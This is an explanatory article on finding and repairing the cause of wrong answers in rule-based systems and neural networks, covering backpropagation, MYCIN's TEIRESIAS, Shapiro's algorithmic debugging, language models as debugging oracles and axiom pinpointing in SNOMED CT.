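# Finding and repairing the cause of an error in rule-based systems and neural networks

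## What it means to blame one part for a wrong answer

In artificial intelligence, fault localisation means finding the part of a system that causes a wrong answer, and repair means changing that part without spoiling the answers that were right. Repairing a set of rules in this way is called revision. Blame assignment is wider than localisation, because it divides responsibility for a wrong output among all the parts that helped to produce it. These tasks take different forms in knowledge-based systems and neural networks. In a knowledge-based system, such as the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, people write down what the program knows as rules or axioms, and a reader can check each one. In a trained neural network, the knowledge is stored in numbers, often billions of them, that an automatic procedure has adjusted, and few of these numbers mean anything alone.

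### Rule bases and proofs

A rule base is a set of written if-then rules from which a program draws conclusions. Researchers also call it a theory or a knowledge base. Mooney and Ourston (1994), in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, use a small one that defines a cup:

1. A thing is a cup if it is stable, liftable and an open vessel.
2. It is stable if it has a bottom and the bottom is flat.
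3. It is liftable if it is graspable and lightweight.
4. It is graspable if it has a handle.
5. It is graspable if it is small in width and made of styrofoam.
6. It is graspable if it is small in width and ceramic.
7. It is an open vessel if it has a concavity that points upward.

A program can chain these rules together in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the facts about an object and applies every rule whose conditions hold, adding each conclusion to the facts. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether the object is a cup, finds a rule with that conclusion, and treats the rule's conditions as new questions, until it reaches conditions someone can observe directly. A successful run in either direction produces a proof tree, with "cup" at the top, "stable", "liftable" and "open vessel" below it, and observations at the tips. Each branching is one use of one rule,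 so the tree for a false conclusion shows every rule that contributed to it.

Working rule bases are much larger. *Theory Revision via Prior Operationalization* (Ginsberg, 1988) uses an early one for rheumatology, with 367 rules linking 84 observations to 73 hypotheses. A program took about ten hours to list every minimal combination of observations that led to each hypothesis, and it produced 34,522 combinations.

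A rule base can be overly general, overly specific, or both. It is overly general if it proves things it should not, because a rule is false or lacks a condition. If rule 5 loses its condition about width, the rule base can prove that one of Mooney and Ourston's example objects is a cup when it is not. A rule base is overly specific if it fails to prove things it should, because a rule is missing or has an extra condition. Without rule 4, it can no longer prove that two of their three example cups, both ceramic and neither small, are cups.

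False conclusions are the easier kind to trace, since a proof exists. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, explains the procedure with an example from household wiring. The program concludes that a light is on when it is off. The rule behind that conclusion has three conditions, and when asked about each, the user says that one of them, that the light has power, is false. The search then moves to the rule that concluded the light had power, then to the rule for a wire, and then to the rule for a second wire. Both conditions of this last rule are true but its conclusion is false, so the rule is faulty. It names the wrong switch. The user serves as an oracle, a person or program that can say whether an intermediate conclusion is correct. The user needs to know only how the house is wired, not how the program reasons.

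When a program fails to derive a true conclusion, there is no proof to trace. The search must instead go through the rules that should have applied. At each step, it follows a condition that is true but that the program cannot prove, until it reaches a statement for which a rule or fact is missing.

### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. To compute its value, a unit multiplies the value of each unit feeding into it by the connection's weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting values are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

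*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a way to set a neural network's weights by training. A forward pass computes the output y for each training case and compares it with the desired output d. The total error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², summed over cases and output units. A backward pass, called backpropagation, then computes the derivative ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. It starts at the output, where the derivative with respect to y is y − d, and uses the chain rule to carry the result back one layer at a time. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step against its derivative, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, and the process repeats.

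One of their networks learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, in the form "Colin has an aunt: who?". After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, it also answered the other four correctly. In the layer that received the person's name, one unit had learned to separate English from Italian people, another recorded the generation, and a third the branch of the family, though nobody had assigned them these roles. "Graspable" in the cup rules has a name and a definition before the program runs, whereas people have to discover a network's intermediate concepts afterwards, if it has any they can recognise.

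Current language models are transformers, a later design also trained by backpropagation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each. Every layer updates these lists in two stages. First, an attention block copies information between tokens, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's list separately, using two or more large tables of weights. Both blocks add their results to the existing lists, so every layer can contribute to a wrong word in the output.

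### The credit assignment problem

The problem of dividing responsibility is older than expert systems and backpropagation. Arthur Samuel encountered it in a program that learned to play checkers, which he described in 1959. The program scored a board position as a weighted sum of 16 properties, compared that score with the one it got by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to adjust the weights. At first it skipped positions where the difference was small. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that, as a result, credit went to the positions that allowed spectacular moves and not to the earlier, quieter ones that had prepared them. Samuel then let the program look back over more moves until the difference was large enough to act on. This helped a good deal, but he noted that it could now assign credit too far back, and that nobody had a precise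 way to assign it correctly.

Two years later, Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) stated the problem in general terms. A game of chess yields one signal, a win or a loss, which depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked whether, if there were a million decisions, each could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only where the decisions were nearly independent, and that machines built that way could not solve much.

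Minsky used a program by Friedberg as a cautionary example. It generated 64-instruction programs for tasks as simple as combining two bits. Whenever a random program succeeded, the system made each of its instructions more likely to appear in the same place again. This method took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, so scoring instructions individually gives the system very little information. The same problem may affect any method that scores a network's weights one by one.

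*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes temporal credit assignment, which assigns credit or blame to actions in a sequence, such as the moves of a game, from structural credit assignment, which assigns it to the individual parameters of a network. Finding a faulty rule or weight is a structural credit assignment problem.

Structural blame is only the first step in a repair. Ginsberg (1989), in *Knowledge Base Refinement and Theory Revision*, divided improving a rule base into localising the error, generating possible revisions, and testing and selecting among them. By his criteria, the revised theory should handle all the known cases, keep the old theory's vocabulary and as much of its structure as possible, and give reasonable grounds for trusting it on future cases. His program also followed the principle that correcting an overly specific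 rule must not make it overly general elsewhere, or the reverse.

### A penguin and a two-weight network

In the first of Ginsberg's steps, logic alone can identify the statements that might be wrong but cannot choose among them. Suppose a rule base contains the rules "penguins are birds" and "birds fly" and the fact "Tweety is a penguin". Together they prove that Tweety flies, but someone then observes that Tweety does not. The proof needs all three statements, so removing any one of them restores consistency.

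Most people would blame "birds fly" because of what they know about birds. Counting changes does not identify the best repair, since each candidate deletes exactly one statement. Deleting "birds fly" stops the program from concluding that a sparrow flies, while deleting "penguins are birds" stops it from applying any other rules about birds to penguins. Rewriting "birds fly" as "birds other than penguins fly" loses the fewest conclusions, but it is a new rule, and the contradiction does not determine its wording.

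Philosophers of science know this problem from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist and the error was in Newton's mechanics. W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. He held that even the observation is open to doubt, and that in practice people change as few beliefs as they can and choose the ones least central to them. That preference is one form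 of minimal change, the requirement that a repair alter as little as possible, which formal theories of belief revision try to make exact.

In a neural network, more parts could be to blame for a wrong answer. Suppose the smallest two-layer network, y = w2·w1·x, has weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 3. For the input x = 1, it outputs 6, but the target is 3. Any pair of weights whose product is 3 corrects the error, so we could change w1 to 1, change w2 to 1.5, or change both. Infinitely many pairs work, and we can't distinguish them by testing the network on any input, because they all make it compute y = 3x.

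Backpropagation handles the case as follows. The error is ½(6 − 3)² = 4.5, and its derivative with respect to y is 6 − 3 = 3. The derivative for each weight is that 3 multiplied by everything else on the path:

∂E/∂w1 = 3 · w2 · x = 9

∂E/∂w2 = 3 · w1 · x = 6

Both weights receive a share of the blame, so both change. With a step size of 0.05 they become 1.55 and 2.7, and the output falls to about 4.19. A long run of very small steps ends near w1 = 1.19 and w2 = 2.53. There is also no single minimal repair, because the 'smallest' change depends on how change is measured. Changing only one weight is enough if the aim is to alter as few as possible, but the repair that moves the weights the shortest total distance changes both, to about 1.14 and 2.63.

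The larger share falls on w1 only because w2, the number that multiplies it, happens to be larger than w1. That share measures how sensitive the error is to a small change in w1, which is useful for training but is different from finding what went wrong. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of learning methods, takes the training view and treats credit assignment as most useful when it identifies the parameters that contribute most to improving performance.

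A network can learn well even from an inaccurate diagnosis of how much each unit contributed to an error. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues showed this in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). Backpropagation assigns blame to a unit by multiplying the error by the weights that lead from that unit to the output. They replaced those weights with fixed random numbers, in the backward pass only. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the network ended with 2.1% errors, against 2.4% for ordinary backpropagation. The random signals at first pointed nearly at right angles to the correct ones, but training brought the forward weights into rough, though never full, agreement with the random weights. The tasks were small, and according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), finding a strictly local learning rule that matches backpropagation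 at the scale of large language models is still an open problem.

### Three questions about a faulty part

Finding the faulty part can therefore mean finding the part that produced the error, a part that someone could change to remove it, or the part that they should change. These are often the same part, but assuming that they always are causes much confusion.

Changing a rule can remove an error that the rule did not cause. If rule 4, the one about handles, is missing from the cup rules, the gap causes the error and no existing rule is to blame. Mooney and Ourston's program still looks first for conditions whose removal would make the two lost cups provable again, and the smallest such change is to delete "small in width" from rule 6. This removes the error, but rule 6 would then make anything ceramic graspable, and a light, wide ceramic bowl with a flat bottom would count as a cup. The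 program therefore checks each deletion against all its examples, and learns a new rule if the deletion lets in something that is not a cup. Whether it finds the right repair depends on whether the examples include such an object.

Suppose someone changed w2 in the two-weight network from 1.5 to 3. Then w2 produced the error, even though backpropagation assigns w1 the larger share of the blame. Finding out that w2 produced the error takes a record of the change or an experiment on the network's internal states. One such experiment is causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores individual internal states to see which of them bring back the right answer. Finding a repair is easy, since changing either weight can correct the answer.

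The third depends on what else the network is used for. Suppose the middle unit also feeds a second output, which is correct. Changing w1 would then make that output wrong, so only w2 can be changed safely. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect this, because the second output has no error yet and adds nothing to either derivative. The share of blame on w1 is still 9.

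## Questioning an expert: MYCIN's debugger and Shapiro's program debugging

In the household wiring example, a user who knew only how the house was wired could lead a program to its faulty rule by answering its questions. Randall Davis and Ehud Shapiro developed this kind of questioning for different purposes. Davis, at Stanford in the 1970s, wanted doctors to be able to correct a medical expert system without a programmer's help. Shapiro, at Yale in the early 1980s, wanted an algorithm for finding errors in logic programs and a proof that it would always find one.

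### A wrong diagnosis in MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system that interviewed a doctor about a patient with an infection, inferred which organisms were the likely cause and recommended antibiotics. It chained backward through its rules, and each rule attached a number to its conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported it. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert find and correct errors in MYCIN's rules. TEIRESIAS kept a detailed record of each consultation, including which rules fired and which condition stopped each of the others. Davis assumed that the part of MYCIN that applied the rules worked correctly, so any error had to be in the rules.

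In a session from December 1975, MYCIN concluded that a patient's blood infection came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert answered that *Pseudomonas* did not belong and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS offered to guide the search for the cause and started with the *Pseudomonas* conclusion, which only Rule 184 had produced. According to this rule, if an organism's category is unknown, and it is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas*.

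The expert said the rule was correct but should not have fired for this patient, because the category should have been identified as Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marked the condition that had stopped each one. One applied to infants with meningitis and the other to infections caught in hospital. The expert said both were correct and neither should have fired here, so a rule had to be missing.

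By this stage the expert only had to supply a rule that would identify this patient's organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. The expert typed in English that if the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for that category. TEIRESIAS translated this into code by matching keywords, then translated the code back into English for the expert to approve. Its first translation turned the two conditions into four, and the expert fixed it with a few editing commands.

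TEIRESIAS then reran the consultation with the patient's stored answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared and both missing organisms appeared. One new rule corrected all three errors because a known category blocked Rule 184 and allowed another rule that used the category to fire. The missing rule had led to a false conclusion because Rule 184 treats the absence of a category as evidence.

The session was a demonstration. Davis had made the gap by deleting a rule, which he chose to show many of the program's features at once. The rerun also covered only this patient, so it could not show whether the new rule would make the diagnosis wrong for another patient.

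### How TEIRESIAS noticed a missing condition

Before accepting the new rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with a rule model, a statistical summary of the existing rules on the same topic. The program built these models itself by counting which conditions tended to occur together. The model used in this session summarized six rules about an organism's category. Among them, rules with conditions on the site of the culture and the type of infection usually also had one on the portal of entry, where the organism had entered the body. The expert's rule had the first two conditions but not the third.

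TEIRESIAS pointed this out and offered to write the condition. It filled in the gastrointestinal tract because the expert had given that answer about this patient earlier, and the expert accepted the condition. TEIRESIAS also reported that most such rules draw a conclusion about the organism's identity, but the expert declined to add one.

Filling the blank from the current case guarantees that the new condition holds for this patient, but Davis admitted that the right condition might be more general, in which case the suggestion makes the rule too specific. Rule models also influenced how TEIRESIAS interpreted the expert's English. TEIRESIAS scored each possible interpretation by how well it matched the words and the model, and gave the model more weight. Davis remarked that the system therefore tended to hear what it expected to hear. Patterns in the existing rules could thus shape new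 rules, whether or not those patterns were medically sound.

TEIRESIAS also ranked the models by the number and strength of the rules behind them, so an expert could ask which topics most needed new rules. The ranking was only a rough guide, since three or four rules may cover one topic completely while a hundred are too few for another.

### Recording why a rule is believed

TEIRESIAS had no information about why any of MYCIN's rules should be true, so an expert who said that a rule was wrong also had to explain what was wrong with it. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) tried to give a program enough background to propose the explanation itself. They worked with the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system that inferred the geology around a borehole from the tilt of the rock layers it passed through.

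One of its rules identified a late fault, a break that formed after the surrounding rock had been compacted. The rule applied if the system had already found an ordinary fault and the tilt readings above it showed a certain pattern less than 50 feet long. Smith and his colleagues stored the reasons for this rule in a justification structure, a network that links a rule to the beliefs from which it follows. Late faults distort the rock just above them, and because compacted rock is stiff, the distorted layer is thin. In the Gulf Coast region it is less than 13 feet thick and lies at an angle of less than 75 degrees. A borehole crosses a layer of thickness t and angle θ over a length of t / cos θ, so the pattern should be shorter than 13 / cos 75°, or about 50 feet.

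To help trace errors, each link in the network also specified which errors in a supporting belief could cause which errors in the belief above it, and each belief had a type: true by definition, part of geological theory, a statistical generalisation or a default assumption.

Suppose a user tells the system that it has missed a late fault. The pattern is there, but it is longer than the 50 feet the rule allows, so that condition is too specific. The program works down through the network and ignores anything true by definition. It considers beliefs from geological theory only if nothing else explains the failure. It also rules out beliefs whose failure would have had a different effect. For example, the rule assumes that the borehole wall has not caved in, but a cave-in would make the pattern shorter. The remaining possible causes are the 13-foot limit on thickness and the 75-degree limit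 on the angle, either of which could be too low.

The program would next try to measure the thickness and angle in this case. It might be best to leave the rule alone if the case was a rare exception, but someone should raise the limit if the assumption often failed. Smith and colleagues described many of their rules as convenient falsehoods. A strictly correct rule about late faults would need many more conditions, including the angle of the fault, which a user rarely knows. A single counterexample is not enough reason to change such a rule.

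The main difficulty was the amount of extra knowledge required. The researchers had assembled about 65 supporting beliefs by hand for this one rule, and they warned that collecting so many for every rule could seriously burden specialists. They had also built a prototype that derived rules from an approximate theory and recorded the justifications as it went, but they did not yet know how well this would work in a field as imperfectly understood as geology.

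### Shapiro's argument that a faulty clause must exist

Shapiro's thesis, *Algorithmic Program Debugging* (1982), published as a book in 1983, dealt with Prolog programs. A Prolog program is a set of clauses, which are if-then rules or plain facts, and running it amounts to searching for a proof. In *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* (2023), Drabent credits Shapiro with algorithms for three types of error: the program returns a wrong answer because it is too general, fails to return a right one because it is too specific, or never stops.

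As in the wiring example, Shapiro's algorithm searches the proof tree of a wrong answer for a clause with true premises and a false conclusion, judged by what the programmer intended. Such a clause is wrong regardless of the rest of the program.

The tree of a wrong answer always contains at least one false statement with no false statement directly below it. The statement at the top is false, so a search can start there and keep moving down to a false statement directly below for as long as there is one. The tree is finite, so the search must end at such a statement. If that statement has others below it, the clause that produced it has true premises and a false conclusion. If it has nothing below it, it is one of the program's plain facts, and that fact is false.

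The argument holds for a program with any number of errors, although each search is guaranteed to find just one of them. It does not apply directly to MYCIN, because MYCIN's rules express degrees of evidence. A rule that gives weak evidence for an organism can be correct even when a patient meets all its conditions but has an infection caused by a different organism. A false conclusion from true premises therefore does not prove that the rule is wrong.

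### A faulty insertion sort

Insertion sort puts a list in order by sorting everything after the first item and then inserting the first item in the right place. Drabent (2020), in *The Prolog Debugger and Declarative Programming. Examples*, uses a faulty version based on one of Shapiro's. In words, its five clauses are:

1. Sorting a list means sorting everything after its first item, then inserting the first item into the result.
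2. Sorting the empty list gives the empty list.
3. Inserting X into the empty list gives a list with only X in it.
4. If X ≤ Y, inserting X into a list that starts with Y puts X at the front.
5. If Y > X, inserting X into a list that starts with Y keeps Y at the front and inserts X into the rest.

Given the list (2, 1, 3), the program returns (2, 3, 1). This is the proof tree, with each statement's premises indented below it:

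- Sorting (2, 1, 3) gives (2, 3, 1)
  - Sorting (1, 3) gives (3, 1)
    - Sorting (3) gives (3)
      - Sorting the empty list gives the empty list
      - Inserting 3 into the empty list gives (3)
    - Inserting 1 into (3) gives (3, 1)
      - 3 > 1
      - Inserting 1 into the empty list gives (1)
  - Inserting 2 into (3, 1) gives (2, 3, 1)
    - 2 ≤ 3

The user has already rejected the statement at the top. The algorithm then presents the statements below it to the user, and moves down whenever one is false. The computer can check comparisons such as 3 > 1 itself.

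| Statement | User's verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting (1, 3) gives (3, 1) | False | Look at the statements below it |
| Sorting (3) gives (3) | True | Skip everything below it |
| Inserting 1 into (3) gives (3, 1) | False | Look at the statements below it |
| Inserting 1 into the empty list gives (1) | True | Stop |

"Inserting 1 into (3) gives (3, 1)" is false, and both statements below it are true. Clause 5 produced it, so that clause is wrong. It should keep Y at the front only if X is greater than Y, but the comparison is the wrong way round. The user found this out by answering four questions about sorting, without reading the program.

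The algorithm cannot narrow the error down further than the clause. A programmer could correct "Y > X" by swapping the letters or by changing the symbol to "<", and each correction leaves a different part of the original in place. Drabent makes the general point that we cannot consistently label one fragment of a wrong clause as the error, because the clause has several possible corrections.

### How many questions it takes

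The four questions above came from a search that started at the top of the tree. This search may need a question for every premise at each level, so the total can reach the depth of the tree multiplied by the largest number of premises in a clause. The search is therefore quick for shallow trees but slow for deep, narrow ones.

Another method steps through the computation and asks the user whether each result is correct as the program completes it. The first false result must come from a faulty clause, because the user has already approved everything below it. In the sorting example this takes five questions. In general it may take almost as many questions as there are statements in the tree, which is impractical for a long computation.

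Shapiro's divide-and-query method chooses each question to split the remaining tree as evenly as possible. If the chosen statement is false, there is a faulty clause at or below it in the tree, and the algorithm searches only that part. If the statement is true, the algorithm discards that part and searches the rest. For the sorting program, the tree has eight statements, not counting comparisons. The best first question is whether sorting (3) gives (3), because that statement and the two below it come closest to half the tree. It is true, which leaves five statements. The next question is whether inserting 1 into (3) gives (3, 1). It is false, which leaves two statements, and a third question identifies the faulty clause.

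The reduction in questions is much greater in large trees. If no clause has more than b premises, there is always a question that leaves at most about b / (b + 1) of the tree to search, whichever way the user answers. A tree of n statements therefore needs at most about b log₂ n questions. With at most two premises per statement, a tree of 1,000 statements needs no more than about 20 questions, while stepping through it could take almost 1,000.

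These counts treat all questions as equally hard. Drabent objects that one question may take far more effort than another, and that a fixed order forces users to answer difficult questions they might have avoided. He recommends giving users a browser for the proof tree instead, so they can choose where to look, postpone hard questions and change earlier answers.

### Missing answers and endless runs

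The reversed comparison in clause 5 makes the program overly specific as well as overly general, because it prevents the program from ever returning the correct answer, (1, 2, 3). To return it, the program would have to insert 2 into (1, 3). Clause 4 does not apply because 2 is greater than 1, and clause 5 does not apply because 1 is not greater than 2.

A missing answer has no proof tree, so the algorithm records each call the program made and all the answers that call returned, and asks whether any required answer is absent. In another of Drabent's examples, the comparison is correct but clause 3 is missing, so sorting (3, 2, 1) returns nothing. The nested calls to sort (2, 1) and then (1) also return nothing. Sorting the empty list works, but inserting 1 into the empty list returns nothing when it should return (1). No clause applies to this call, so there is nothing below it to examine,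 and the fault lies in the definition of insertion. This diagnosis is less exact than the one for a wrong answer. It identifies a whole group of clauses and an answer they should have produced, and the programmer has to work out which clause to add or change.

A run that never ends does not leave a completed tree of either type, but it does leave a chain of unfinished calls. Suppose the comparison is right but clause 5 mistakenly inserts X into the whole list again instead of the rest of it. Inserting 3 into (1, 2) then leads to the same insertion over and over. In a correct program the list gets shorter with each insertion call, and no list can keep getting shorter forever, so an endless chain must include a call whose list did not shrink. Either the clause that made that call is wrong, or an earlier step produced a wrong list for it, in which case the search continues as for a wrong answer.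 The user has to know which quantity is supposed to shrink.

### What the oracle has to know

Shapiro's guarantee depends on an oracle that never makes a mistake. Suppose the user mistakenly accepts "inserting 1 into (3) gives (3, 1)". Both premises of "sorting (1, 3) gives (3, 1)" now appear to be true while the statement is false, so the algorithm reports clause 1 as the error, even though that clause is correct. The risk of a mistake grows with the number of questions. If an oracle gives the right answer 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will answer 20 questions without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

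Some of the debugger's questions have no right answer. For example, the sorting tree includes the statement "inserting 2 into (3, 1) gives (2, 3, 1)". Insertion is meant for lists that are already in order, and (3, 1) is not, so the programmer probably never decided what should happen. If the user calls the statement false, the algorithm finds that the statement's only premise, 2 ≤ 3, is true, and reports clause 4 as the error, even though the clause is correct. To make the program match the user's answer, the programmer would have to add a check that the list is in order, which would slow the program down for no benefit.

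Drabent calls this the intended model problem, and believes that it rules out Shapiro's method in many, if not most, practical cases. According to *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019), it may be the main reason people gave up on the method for logic programs. One response is to allow a third verdict, as in *Truth versus information in logic programming* (2013), where the oracle may classify a step as correct, erroneous or inadmissible. Drabent prefers to keep two verdicts and give the programmer two specifications, one listing the answers the program must produce and the other listing those it may produce. A search for a wrong answer checks only whether a statement is allowed, and a search for a missing answer checks only whether it is required. "Inserting 2 into (3, 1) gives (2, 3, 1)" is allowed but not required, so neither search treats it as an error.

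Both remedies work only if the person judging each intermediate statement understands it. A doctor can say whether an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, and a programmer can say whether a list is in order. An oracle could not usefully judge the value of one unit inside a neural network unless someone had first established what that unit represents.

### Language models as oracles

Human experts are slow and expensive, and several researchers have tried giving their role to a language model. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this with Shapiro's method in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. A language model wrote a Prolog program for each puzzle. If the program failed on the examples, a second program recorded its proof tree.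 The language model then received the tree, with instructions to start at the top, skip everything below a correct result, and look for an incorrect result whose premises were all correct. It rewrote the program and tried again, up to nine times.

The researchers separated the effect of the proof trees from the effect of trying again. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34.0% of the puzzles with its first programs. When it could revise them after seeing error messages and failed outputs, it solved 49.2%, and with proof trees as well it solved 56.7%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 31.1%, 43.3% and 53.3%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, rose from 85.0% to 98.3% with the full method, but the researchers did not test it with revision alone, so it is unclear how much the proof trees contributed.

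The method helped much less when the first program was far from correct, because finding a faulty clause is of little use if the whole approach is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved its own programs only from 3.8% to 5.0%, but improved a set of Gemini 3 Pro's programs from 27.9% to 42.9%.

On I-RAVEN-X, a test in which the solver infers the rule behind a table of symbols, the gain looked far larger. A Qwen model writing in Prolog solved 39.6% of the problems with ordinary feedback and 88.6% with proof trees, even though it could query the oracle at most five times per problem. But it solved 81.6% with ordinary feedback when it wrote in Python, so much of the difference may reflect its weakness in Prolog.

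Qiu and colleagues chose a language model as the oracle because checking a single step should be easier than producing a whole solution. They report how many puzzles were solved, but not how often the model misjudged a step. A wrong verdict does little harm here, because a bad repair will fail on the examples and the model can try again.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how often language models identify the step that caused a failure, in a harder setting. They collected records of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Three experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have turned each failure into a success. Language models then tried to find that step by reading the whole record at once, by judging one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving the record and choosing the half that seemed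 to contain the mistake. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

Those models, which include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are probably out of date. The records were also harder to search than a proof tree. A step in a conversation has no fixed list of premises, so approving the steps before it does not prove that it is at fault. The experts found the work difficult too, spending about 84 hours on 184 failures, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first verdicts.

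## Amputated fingers in a medical terminology: finding the axioms behind a false conclusion

SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary for medical records, with concepts for diseases, procedures and parts of the body. The axioms in its January 2005 release implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of the hand. A program derived this false conclusion from the definitions, and finding the faulty axioms manually would have meant searching through 379,704 of them. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, narrowed the search to six axioms in about half a second. Unlike Shapiro's debugger, their method did not need an expert to answer questions.

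SNOMED CT is an ontology, a set of axioms that define the concepts of a field and the relations between them. Its axioms are written in EL, a description logic with so few ways of building a definition that a program can quickly work out which concepts fall under which others. In *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL*, Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn found that the same error extended to the arm, with finger amputations classified under arm amputations.

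### How the definitions produced the error

SNOMED CT's designers wanted a program to conclude that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. EL cannot state directly that a part of a part belongs to the whole, so they used a workaround with three concepts for each part of the body. For the hand, these are the whole hand, the proper parts of the hand, and the "hand structure", which covers both. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn reproduce the problem in a miniature ontology of twelve axioms. Six of them matter here, slightly simplified:

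- a. An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
- b. An amputation of a hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
- c. Every finger structure is a proper part of the hand.
- d. Every proper part of the hand is a hand structure.
- e. An injury to a finger is an injury whose site is a finger structure.
- f. An injury to a hand is an injury whose site is a hand structure.

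The definitions in a, b, e and f work in both directions, so anything that fits the description falls under the concept. The site of a finger amputation is a finger structure by axiom a and also a hand structure by c and d. The operation therefore fits the description in b and is an amputation of the hand.

Deleting axiom c or d would remove the error, but both also support the correct conclusion about injuries. The mistake is in a and b, which should refer to the whole finger and the whole hand. Changing only a would keep the error, since a whole finger is also a finger structure and the rest of the chain still applies. Changing only b would remove the error, but the loss of a fingertip would still count as an amputation of the finger.

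### Searching 379,704 axioms

The set {a, b, c, d} is a justification, a minimal set of axioms that produces the conclusion. If any one of them is removed, the other three no longer prove it. Finding justifications is called axiom pinpointing, a name that Peñaloza's *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing* dates to 2003.

The simplest method removes axioms one at a time, checks after each removal whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the axiom back only if it doesn't. The axioms left at the end form a justification. This method needs one check per axiom in the ontology.

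A faster method splits the ontology in half. If one half is enough to prove the conclusion, the method discards the other half and splits again. If neither half is enough, it searches each half in turn while keeping the necessary axioms from the other. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn estimate that finding a justification of nine axioms this way takes about a hundred checks.

Their own contribution was to discard most of the ontology first. The program starts with the name "amputation of a finger" and collects every other name it can reach. Whenever it has collected all the names on the left-hand side of an axiom, it keeps that axiom and collects the names on the right-hand side. In the miniature ontology, the program keeps eight of the twelve axioms and drops both definitions of injuries. They proved that the axioms it keeps, called a module, include every justification for any conclusion about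 the starting concept.

| Method | Axioms to search | Time for the finger error |
|---|---|---|
| One axiom at a time | 379,704 | Unfinished after 24 hours |
| Repeated halving | 379,704 | 26 minutes |
| Module first, then halving | 57 | About half a second |

The justification had six axioms instead of four because the real terminology records the site of an operation in a more complicated way, but the cause was the same. The program then removed each of the six from the module in turn. The conclusion disappeared every time, so there was no other justification.

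Baader and Suntisrivaraporn repeated the search for 27,477 conclusions, about 0.5% of those that follow from SNOMED CT. The average module had 53 axioms. Justifications averaged seven axioms, and the largest had 36. Each took about a second to find. On modules this small, removing one axiom at a time was faster than halving. An expert can read seven axioms but still has to decide which is wrong.

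### Breaking every justification at once

About 32% of the sampled conclusions had more than one justification. A repair then has to break all of them, because any that survives still proves the conclusion. Suppose the rule base about Tweety contains a redundant rule:

1. Tweety is a penguin.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. Birds fly.
4. Penguins fly.

The false conclusion that Tweety flies has two justifications, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4}. Removing axiom 1 breaks both. Keeping axiom 1 requires removing axiom 4 and either axiom 2 or axiom 3. The minimal repairs are therefore {1}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. Each is a minimal hitting set, meaning that it contains at least one member of every justification and no smaller subset of it does.

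*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives a general theory of diagnosis for any system made of components, such as an electronic circuit. The theory starts from a logical description of how each component behaves when it works. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one component must be faulty. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that assuming they are faulty and the rest work removes the contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict set, because otherwise all the components in some conflict set would be assumed to work.

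His main example is a circuit of five gates that adds three bits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs the reverse. The minimal conflict sets are {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, where each label stands for a gate. The diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, the same pattern as in the Tweety example.

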